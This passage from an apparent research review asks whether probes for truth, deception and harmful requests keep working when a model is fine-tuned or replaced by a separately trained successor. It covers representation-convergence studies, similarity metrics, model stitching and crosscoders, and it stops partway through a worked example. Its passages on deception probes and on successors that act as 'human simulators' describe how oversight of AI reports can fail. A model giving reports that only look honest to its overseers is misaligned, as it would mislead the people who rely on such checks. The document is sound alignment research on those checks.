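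A coarser concept may therefore be available where the exact one isn't. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a mirror that may fog up and skin that may get goose pimples, depending on the temperature. The temperature explains why the two go together, but it can't be worked out exactly from either one. If both happen at about the same temperatures, though, either one is nearly enough to answer the yes/no question of whether the room is in that range.

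In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove that such a variable always exists when a noisier natural latent does, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in the proof. Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) then gave a computer-checked proof, produced with the help of language models, that the sharper variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one. Contributors later lowered the factor to 96 and showed that it can't be less than 1.948. If the noisy latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows an error of about 1.8 bits, which is more than any yes/no answer contains, but a factor of 96 allows only about 0.1 bits.

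Other models have many latents that cover overlapping groups of observations, rather than one latent per pair. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation scores such models by how efficiently they attach each latent to the observations it influences. If two models both score perfectly, each concept in one has a counterpart in the other, once we include the more general concepts above it. This guarantee also requires that a few observations be enough to identify a concept. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that natural latents are a special case of this theory.

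### Hidden facts and the search for the translation

Redundancy is a strong requirement for an honesty check. In the SmartVault story, the owner asks about the diamond because the video might be fake. Whether the diamond is in the vault is therefore not a function of the video, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a pair of observations that includes the video. The guarantee most easily covers concepts for which a direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answers. A commenter on *Natural Latents* similarly objects that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine.

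The observations don't have to be sensor readings, however. In the gas example, they are the states of huge numbers of molecules that nobody measures. The two observations could be the physical states of two halves of the vault's contents, and "a diamond is there" might well be a natural latent over those states. But then the owner needs a reason to think the AI's predictions about these states match the owner's own, and watching the video can't provide one.

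Even when every condition holds, the theorem proves only that a function from B to A exists. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. In a messy mismatch, the function could also be very complicated. Lorell's proof doesn't yet construct the sharper variable. On LessWrong, one of the paper's authors said that anyone trying to apply this work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused" about it. They intend to work out a theory of agency first.

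One hope for the diamond-making AI was that programmers could make the search easier by restricting the AI to models written in a rich causal language, with objects, causes and a list of categories. With luck, the simplest model that explained the data would include diamond as, say, category 803,844, and the programmers would know to look for it in the list. This approach assumes that the category will be there. Natural latents give a reason to expect some categories to be there whatever language the model uses, but they don't provide a list to search. The two ideas could therefore work well together, although a model could still use the causal language to simulate another program whose categories nobody can read. The programmers might also have to search the list again after every ontology shift.

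## Whether separately trained models converge on the same concepts

The laboratory's staff would need theorems less if new models tended to learn familiar concepts anyway. Natural latents are one theoretical reason to expect this, and researchers have also looked for it in trained networks. The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when developers train them on different data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as shadows of the world, and models that learn from enough of them should arrive at similar representations of it.

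### The hypothesis and its three causes

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did better on a set of standard image tasks also represented images more similarly. They also ran Wikipedia pictures through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures, even though most of the vision models were trained without text and the language models without images.

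"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three causes of convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves a model with fewer options. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, and this bias may strengthen as the networks grow.

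Each proposed cause of convergence has a weakness. Huh and colleagues accept that the argument from training on many tasks doesn't cover special-purpose systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, because shortcuts may work best for them. The argument from model size assumes that there is one best representation, but there may be many equally good ones. The simplest fit depends on the features one starts with, as in Armstrong's account of natural refactorings.

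They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to them approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If mould and cloudy broth each appear in 10% of records and appear together in 5%, the value is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. Now suppose that photographs and words both record the same events without losing any information. The probabilities are then the same in both, so an image model and a text model learn the same similarities.

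Real observations lose information. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a short caption omits most of a picture. Huh and colleagues found that language and vision models agreed more when captions were more detailed, which fits their expectation that shared information limits how far two models can converge.

They also expect a simple function to translate between two well-aligned representations. For a developer who wants honest reports from a successor, the hope rests on four premises:

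1. Separately trained models become more similar as they become more capable.
2. If two models relate inputs to one another in similar ways, there is a usable map between their concepts.
3. The map covers the successor's new concepts as well as the shared ones.
4. The map preserves what is true, and not only which things are near each other.

### Measuring similarity

The positions in two models' lists of activations don't correspond, so researchers run the same inputs through both models and compare how each model arranges them.

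Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. Let X be a table with one row of the first model's activations for each input, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. If each model has only one activation, it is the square of the ordinary correlation.

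Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only local relations. For each input, we list the k inputs closest to it in each model and find the fraction that the two lists share. The overlap is the average of that fraction over all inputs.

Suppose the laboratory's predecessor and successor each place six tubes on a line:

| Tubes | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Two sterile | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
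| Two with dead bacteria | 10 and 11 | 20 and 21 |
| Two with live mould | 20 and 21 | 10 and 11 |

Each tube has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with k = 1 the overlap is 1. For CKA, we subtract the average, 10.5, from every position. The sum of squares is then 401.5 for each model and the sum of products is 201.5, so CKA is (201.5/401.5)², or about 0.25. If we shuffled the tubes in one model at random, both measures would average 1/(n − 1) = 0.2. The overall layouts are therefore hardly more similar than chance, even though the nearest neighbours match perfectly.

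Scores for real models are much lower. In the 2024 study, the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Among the roughly 1,000 pairs tested, they would share about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

### Does similarity grow with capability?

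Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. CKA between unrelated representations rises as the number of activations grows relative to the number of inputs, so wider models score higher by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

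Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one model many times and recompute the final score each time, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. When this adjustment was applied to 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on distances or overall shape, and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

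But this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this score also rose with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

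They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. With a tolerance of 0.1, a link whose length differs by about 10% counts for 37% of a full link. Local agreement fell to 39% of its original level and global agreement to 35%. With a tolerance of 0.01, both fell to about 6%. Any stricter test lowers the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. Models seem to agree much more about which inputs belong together than about how far apart those inputs are.

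The evidence for global agreement may be weaker than it looks, however. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example of the six tubes, each tree has five links. The models share three of them, all between nearest neighbours, but differ on the two that join the three groups. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in real models, where about 88% of the shared links were between nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but the paper could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

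They also question the calibration. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2, and a larger one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.27, so the order reverses. The threshold for a best match follows the layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the layers that match best. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed language-model size in four families, on a scale from −1 to 1:

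| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Two of the families include only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

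Neighbour overlap can also depend on such choices. Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models, as the 2024 study had done. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in neighbour overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. Because a routine data-preparation step reversed the trend, the result needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

Some of the similarity may also come from the networks' design. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. They didn't calibrate CKA, so chance effects of the kind Gröger and colleagues describe may have inflated both figures. But neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435.

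*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines convergence in world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment such as a maze or a pile of loose material. Li and colleagues trained several predictors of the same design, each of which received its images through a different, fixed vision network. During training, the predictors with transformer vision networks mostly grew more alike, although their similarity did not rise steadily at later checkpoints. The predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional network, did not converge with the others. It was also the worst planner on most tasks, so its failure to converge could reflect poor performance as well as the different design of its vision network.

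More training data seems to make models more similar. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) looked for properties that predict how similar two models are, and found that similarity rose with the amount of training data used for the less-trained model of the pair. The first premise probably holds for neighbour relations among general-purpose models that learned from similar data, but the studies give little reason to extend it to exact distances.

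### From shared neighbours to a usable map

Suppose the laboratory maps the successor's positions for the six tubes onto the predecessor's. The successor places a new tube, which contains a trace of live mould, at 5.5, halfway between the sterile and the mouldy tubes. If the laboratory assumes the tube also belongs halfway between them in the predecessor, the map puts it at 10.5, in the middle of the dead bacteria. This is wrong, even though each of the original six tubes has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

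A more flexible map could avoid the mistake, but the laboratory would need labelled tubes from the gap to fit that map. The successor's order could also make an old check fail. A probe that detected live mould in the predecessor by looking for positions above 15 would flag only the dead bacteria in the successor.

Low similarity doesn't rule out a good map either. Many networks end with a linear step, which multiplies their last activations h by a table of weights W. If we replace h with Vh, for any invertible matrix V, and W with WV⁻¹, the output stays the same. The new activations can be stretched and skewed enough to lower CKA, yet multiplying them by V⁻¹ recovers the old ones exactly. Shi and colleagues found this in a simple network trained to reproduce its inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, separate runs settled on different versions, and none of 48 pairs of runs met their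 standard for agreement on distances or neighbours, however much data they used. With the penalty, the runs agreed reliably once they had enough data. So a similarity score can reflect a training detail that doesn't affect what the model can express.

The number of test inputs also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports, as Shi and colleagues describe it, that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues found a similar fall using ten neighbours, with median overlap dropping from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. The lower figure is about one shared neighbour for every twelve images, still about 14 times the chance level. They attribute the fall at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest images in a large collection are much more alike than the ten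 nearest in a small one.

This matters for translation because hard questions often depend on fine distinctions. Two models may both group pictures of laboratories together but disagree about which two cloudy tubes are most alike. Pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights kept nearly the same overlap as the test set grew, so models can agree on fine distinctions when they share the same data and design. A successor trained from scratch usually shares neither with its predecessor.

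Agreement also varies with depth in the network. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models agree on how to read a problem but not on how to solve it. If that is right, a map might translate the successor's reading of a sample but fail on its conclusion, which is what an honesty check needs.

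### Concepts that only the successor has

A similarity score averages over test inputs, so it can stay high even when a rare but important concept goes missing. Suppose the successor regroups the 1% of batches that carry the unnamed hazard and leaves the rest in place. Those batches get new neighbours, and some other batches lose one. The overlap would normally fall by only about 0.02, so a developer comparing scores would see near-perfect agreement between the two models.

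Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models arrange common English words. Agreement fell steadily as the words became rarer, even when they compared only words of a single type, such as nouns. They explain that a model estimates a word's representation from examples, and the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so having a quarter as many roughly doubles the error. Concepts at the edge of what a successor can learn are likely to be rare in its training data, so separately trained models may disagree most about the newest concepts.

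The same paper offers an appealing account of why neighbours match when distances don't. Each input has a short list of attributes, and a model's activations are roughly the sum of one direction for each attribute, plus noise:

activations = A × (Z · M) + noise

Z is a list of 0s and 1s marking which attributes an input has, M gives the strength of each attribute, and A holds each attribute's direction. The models share Z but have their own A and M. Inputs that share many attributes will be close together in every good model, though exact distances will vary. A test of this used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The features usually matched better across models than the raw activations did, especially between vision and language models.

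This is decent evidence that models share many attributes. But the formula assumes that every model uses the same list of attributes, and an ontology shift is a change in that list. If the successor has an attribute that its predecessor lacks, the formula can only count the difference as noise. The tested models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, whereas the paper estimates that current frontier models have more than a trillion.

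The original argument for convergence has the same limit. Huh and colleagues expect a model with less information to align with a better-informed one only up to the information they share. The laboratory installs a successor that detects something the old model and the staff miss. The two models could therefore converge completely on everything the staff already understand without giving the staff words for the rest.

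### What is near and what is true

"The sample is contaminated" and "The sample is not contaminated" share most of their words and appear in similar documents, so a model could place them close together. If two models both do this, the sentences will have much the same neighbours in each, and a map between the models that swapped them would barely change the score, even though an honest report depends on telling them apart.

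Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models might make fewer false statements as they converge on an accurate model of reality, provided that the training data is varied and informative enough. Usama and Chang's results suggest that models can also resemble each other closely when they are wrong. CKA between models averaged 0.897 on the problems that most models got wrong and 0.830 on the problems that most got right. It was also higher when two models gave different answers to a problem than when they gave the same one. Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to solve a mathematical problem. The gap between hard and easy problems is small and comes from uncalibrated scores on groups of about 200 problems, but neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 for hard problems against 0.584 for easy ones).

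They also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probe used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the problems tested. Some information about correctness seems to carry over from one model to another, but the signal is weak and has little effect on the models' answers.

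Shared training data could make this worse. Models that learn from human writing all have to predict what people say, including when people are mistaken. What a technician would believe on seeing a clear plate may therefore be one of the concepts that separately trained models share most reliably. A map that matched the two models' versions of this concept would look excellent, but it would turn the successor into a human simulator.

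Philosophers raise a more general objection to inferring meaning from patterns of similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such methods can't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to tubes of live mould and also to tubes of dead bacteria. It might mean "live mould" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "live mould or dead bacteria" and always be right, and its responses would be the same either way. Finding a state in a second model that responds to the same tubes doesn't help, because the same question arises for both states. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task, which seems a better guide. For example, if the successor throws out a tube of dead bacteria before culturing it, it is treating dead bacteria as live mould.

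*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models arrange their inputs in similar ways but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality itself. It argues that representations can't converge on the world, or on the probability of events in it, because neither is a representation. Defenders of the claim can reply that they mean an accurate representation of those probabilities. That is clearer, but it leaves open whether there is only one such representation, since the same probabilities can be written in many vocabularies.

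Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories approach the truth. But scientists can also agree on a false theory. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed in phlogiston, in good part because they had learned from the same books and done the same experiments. Physics also gives some reason to doubt that one set of concepts is best at every scale. Engineers describe water by its pressure and flow, and chemists describe it by its molecules. Each description is right for some purposes, and neither is a good replacement for the other.

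A simpler explanation of the convergence is that current models learn from the same human record. People chose what to photograph, which instruments to build and which distinctions to put into words, so models that compress this material will tend to pick up human categories whether or not nature has its own. This may be enough in practice, since the laboratory needs a successor that shares the staff's concepts, and it doesn't matter much why. But if this explanation is right, we can expect agreement only while the training data stays the same in the relevant ways. A successor that learned mostly from its own instruments and simulations would be less likely to sort samples as the staff do.

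## How well concepts and honesty checks transfer to a successor

The laboratory can test directly whether the contamination probe it built for this year's model works on next year's by running it on the new model and counting the errors. It can't learn this from similarity scores. It can run the old probe unchanged on a fine-tuned successor, but if the developer trained the successor from scratch, it first needs a map between the two models.

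### A harmfulness probe on eight successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested unchanged probes on four families of open models. Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text, and two successors fine-tuned from it. The successors are the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 using about 800,000 samples.

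The probe detects harmful requests. Tsatsos averaged a base model's activations at one layer over the last eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of each prompt, then trained a linear classifier to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each round of testing used types of prompt that the probe had not trained on. Tsatsos then applied the probe unchanged to each successor and, for comparison, trained a new probe on the successor. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and the angle by which the successor's representation rotated.

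| Base model | Old probe on base | Old / new probe on reasoning model | Rotation | Old / new probe on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

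Moving to a successor changed the old probes' AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes never trained on, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. The new probes did better than the old ones in all eight XSTest comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.033. The old probes therefore kept their accuracy but missed some of what the successors had added.

Changing the test prompts lowered the probes' scores far more than changing the model did. On the same base model, the Llama probe scored 0.908 on XSTest but only 0.669 on OR-Bench, barely better than the 0.640 scored there by a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts. The four base probes also flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

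This experiment tests harmfulness, not honesty. A reader can tell from a prompt's text whether it asks for something harmful, but can't tell from a report's wording whether the report is honest. The labels mark which prompts a well-behaved model should refuse, and Tsatsos didn't measure what any of the models said.

### Why a large rotation can cost so little

Tsatsos measured rotation using the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in each model. The successor's direction differed from the base model's by 17° to 35°. Under distillation, directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

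A probe measures only movement along its direction, w. Suppose unsafe prompts lie one unit from safe ones along w in the base model. If the successor keeps that separation and adds 0.7 units in a perpendicular direction, the line joining the two groups turns by 35°, but the gap the probe measures stays the same.

Even a rotation that does shrink the gap costs less than one might expect. If the two groups form round clouds of equal spread, a turn of θ leaves a share cos θ of the separation between them, which is 82% for the Llama reasoning model. The relation between separation and AUROC is

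AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the separation is in units of the spread. The new probe's 0.930 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. Keeping 82% of that gives 1.71, or an AUROC of about 0.89, so a 35° turn should cost about four points.

The old probes kept 88–98% of the separation in the reasoning models, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. This suggests some of the movement was perpendicular to the probe, though the comparison rests on four averages and the chat models showed no consistent pattern. In any case, the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, so a developer should test the probe itself.

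### Truth and deception probes after fine-tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran a similar test on truth. They found a truth direction by subtracting a model's average activations for simple false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", from its average activations for simple true ones. They built each probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probe scored from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher than the chat model's own probe. Results for Mistral models were similar.

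This is good evidence that fine-tuning can preserve a model's sense of what is true, at least for undisputed facts. It is less direct evidence about honesty checks, because the probe measures whether a model treats a given statement as true, not whether the model's own reports are sincere.

Other concepts in the same models carried over badly. Du and colleagues also found a refusal direction, which separates requests that a model declines from those it accepts. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's direction from the chat model cut them only to 95%. So if one probe transfers, the laboratory can't infer that another will, even between the same two models.

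Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. They scored each head by how well a probe on its output could distinguish answers grounded in a given text or image from hallucinated ones. The scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between base models and their fine-tuned descendants, but at only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and Mistral, which have separate origins. However, the comparison appears to match heads by position, which means little across separately trained networks, so the correlation could be near zero even if both models had equally good heads.

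The evidence on deception is more mixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a study in which, after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, probes still worked on the subject they were trained on, but deception probes trained on other material became less effective. In another study, researchers trained probes on lies they had instructed models to tell, then applied them to fine-tuned models that deceived without being instructed to. The probes worked on one model but failed on another whose reasoning did not match its final answer.

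Further training can also make a probe nearly useless. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes for specific content fell almost to chance within 1,500 more training steps, even though the content was still in the activations. Dingeto ran the same texts through both versions of the model and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) between their activations. This restored the probes in all nine cases without any labels, while rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss.

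Dingeto also tried training the model to keep chosen content readable by adding small linear predictors of that content to its training. In a small Pythia model, fresh probes then detected up to 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.95 or more, compared with 0.77–0.80 without the extra training. A developer could use this to preserve an old concept, but would have to name the concept first.

### Maps between separately trained models

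Model stitching joins two networks with a learned layer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through a smaller model A and a larger model B and recorded the activations h_A and h_B at one layer of each. They then trained two affine maps:

up(h_A) = h_A P + p  and  down(h_B) = h_B Q + q

Training reduces each map's error in predicting one model's activations from the other's. It also penalises pairs of maps that don't recover the original activation when one is applied after the other.

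With these maps, a text can go through the first half of one network and the second half of the other. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave a prediction error of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07 and worse than GPT-2 medium's 2.77. A probe trained on A can be reused on B by applying it to down(h_B). On average over eight datasets, a probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million weights was about as accurate on a 160-million-weight Pythia as a probe trained on the larger model itself. The two Pythia models come from separate training runs, but they share their training data, tokenizer and design.

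Models from different developers may also differ in depth, so a concept from one layer may be spread over several in the other. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes the source model's activations at every layer for the last token of a prompt. For each target layer, the network combines the source layers in a weighted mixture and converts it into the target model's format. Training used about 1,000 conversations per pair of models. Across 42 pairings of seven models from three families, the mapped activation was closest to the target model's own activation for the same test prompt 81–85% of the time. Restricting each target layer to a single source layer made the results worse.

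Relative representations avoid fitting a map. The researcher chooses a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describes every activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of those anchors:

r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k))]

The resulting list has k entries whatever the size of the model, and rotating the activations doesn't change it. A probe trained on one model's lists can therefore run on another's. For example, the laboratory might describe a new tube by its similarity to 48 reference tubes. But if the successor represents a property in a direction perpendicular to all 48 references, that property can only shrink every entry by the same factor, so the list barely records it.

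These methods all need both models' activations for the same inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked without such pairs. An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text. They trained a translator on unrelated collections of embeddings from two models, using a shared intermediate space. They also trained a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trained the translator to make them hard to distinguish. Other training terms push the translator to recover the original embedding when it translates to the other model's space and back, and to preserve the distances between texts.

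The translated embeddings were close to those the other model would have produced for the same text, even when the models had different designs and training data. This is strong evidence that the spaces have similar shapes. But a developer who owns both models can always produce matched pairs, and so doesn't need to match whole collections, which could miss an error on a few rare texts.

### Deception probes on separately trained models

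Sudakov and colleagues used their maps to transfer a probe that predicts hallucinated answers to trivia questions between models. Its average AUROC was 0.66–0.69, depending on which model in a pair was larger. The probe therefore ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one about two times in three, which is better than guessing but not good enough for a laboratory to rely on.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much higher figures for deception. Nyoma asked models from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families about 24 facts, sometimes telling them to give a false answer as part of a story. A probe trained on one family's relative representations, using 48 anchor prompts, detected lies in another family with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was 0.821 when one family lied in a story and the other in a bluffing game.

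Part of this success may come from differences between the prompts. Prompts with instructions to lie were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM remained high, with an AUROC of 0.87–0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Nyoma couldn't separate an effect of length from an unusual sensitivity to the filler in Phi-3. A probe that responds only to the wording of a prompt could transfer to every model, as a human simulator could.

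A general signal of lying would be very useful after an ontology shift, because it might work whatever the lie was about. Nyoma found that a probe trained on lies about geography also detected lies about science and history, though all the lies used the same story format. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on different tasks in one model pointed in largely perpendicular directions and often failed on one another's tasks, with success depending on how similar the tasks were. If a truth probe can't transfer between tasks in the same model, there is little reason to expect it to handle a concept absent from its training.

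High accuracy after transfer doesn't show that a probe detects the intended concept either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts in an image-recognition network. For each concept, they then trained a second probe on pictures that the first had wrongly flagged, such as pictures without horses that the horse probe had labeled as containing one. The second probes averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing. Two models could therefore appear to share the concept of a horse when they share only a representation of horses' usual surroundings.

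### Carrying over a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder's list of features, its dictionary, is expensive to train, so researchers would like to reuse it. The encoder turns an activation h into feature strengths f, and the decoder rebuilds h from f:

f = σ(h E + e)  and  rebuilt h = f D + d

where σ sets weak features to zero. With the stitching maps, Chen and colleagues could rewrite a small model's dictionary for a larger one by replacing E with QE and D with DP, and adjusting the constants. The converted dictionary left 21–42% of the variation unexplained when they moved it from the 2-billion-weight Gemma-2 model to the 9-billion-weight one. It was more useful as a starting point. In the Pythia pair, training a new dictionary from the converted one took 30–50% less computation to reach high accuracy.

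They also rewrote sentences to change the topic but keep the structure. They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently, but some semantic features carried over very well and others hardly at all. Concepts such as contamination are semantic, so the average for a whole dictionary is a poor guide to how well any one of them carries over.

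Fine-tuning usually does less damage. According to Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on Mistral's base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. Using a base model's dictionary worked poorly on an early Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that base features remained relevant in chat models but fired in different patterns, so a feature's label can become inaccurate even if the feature survives.

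Compression seems to be an easier case. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights they targeted in GPT-2 and a small Gemma-2 model, choosing those that were small or received weak inputs. Dictionaries trained on the original models performed about as well on the compressed models as newly trained ones. Pruning the dictionary itself by 25% also did little harm. This form of compression involves no further training, so the model has little opportunity to learn new concepts.

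A dictionary can stop fitting a model even if the model doesn't change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that unfamiliar inputs, such as text in another language, make a model use different directions from the ones its dictionary covers. They use unlabelled activations to rotate the dictionary onto the new directions without changing any feature's strength. They note that this doesn't guarantee the features keep their meanings.

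Crosscoders address the comparison more directly by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature's strength depends on both models' activations for the same text, and each model has its own decoder:

f = σ(h_A E_A + h_B E_B + e)

rebuilt h_A = f D_A + d_A  and  rebuilt h_B = f D_B + d_B

Feature i therefore has one direction in model A and another in model B. If both are long, the models share the feature. If its direction in A has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to rebuilding A and belongs only to B.

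In practice, a direction's length almost never reaches zero, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Researchers therefore usually look for the features whose lengths differ most between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features, and fixes the unwanted directions at zero. This removes the pressure to share. But training could still put a concept that both models have into a feature reserved for one of them, so a researcher should check whether the other model's activations also predict that feature.

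This is the most promising of these methods for finding an ontology shift, because it can return a feature that only the successor has. The laboratory might see a feature that fires on tubes of dead bacteria, but someone would still have to work out what it means.

### What a faithful map leaves out

Most of the transfer tests use concepts that both models have, such as harmful requests and the locations of cities. A map can score perfectly on these tests and still remove a concept that only the successor has.

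Suppose the predecessor has one variable, c, and the successor tracks foreign DNA, g, and live cells, v. Both models process three kinds of tube:

| Tube | Successor (g, v) | Predecessor c |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Live bacteria | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Dead bacteria | (1, 0) | 1 |

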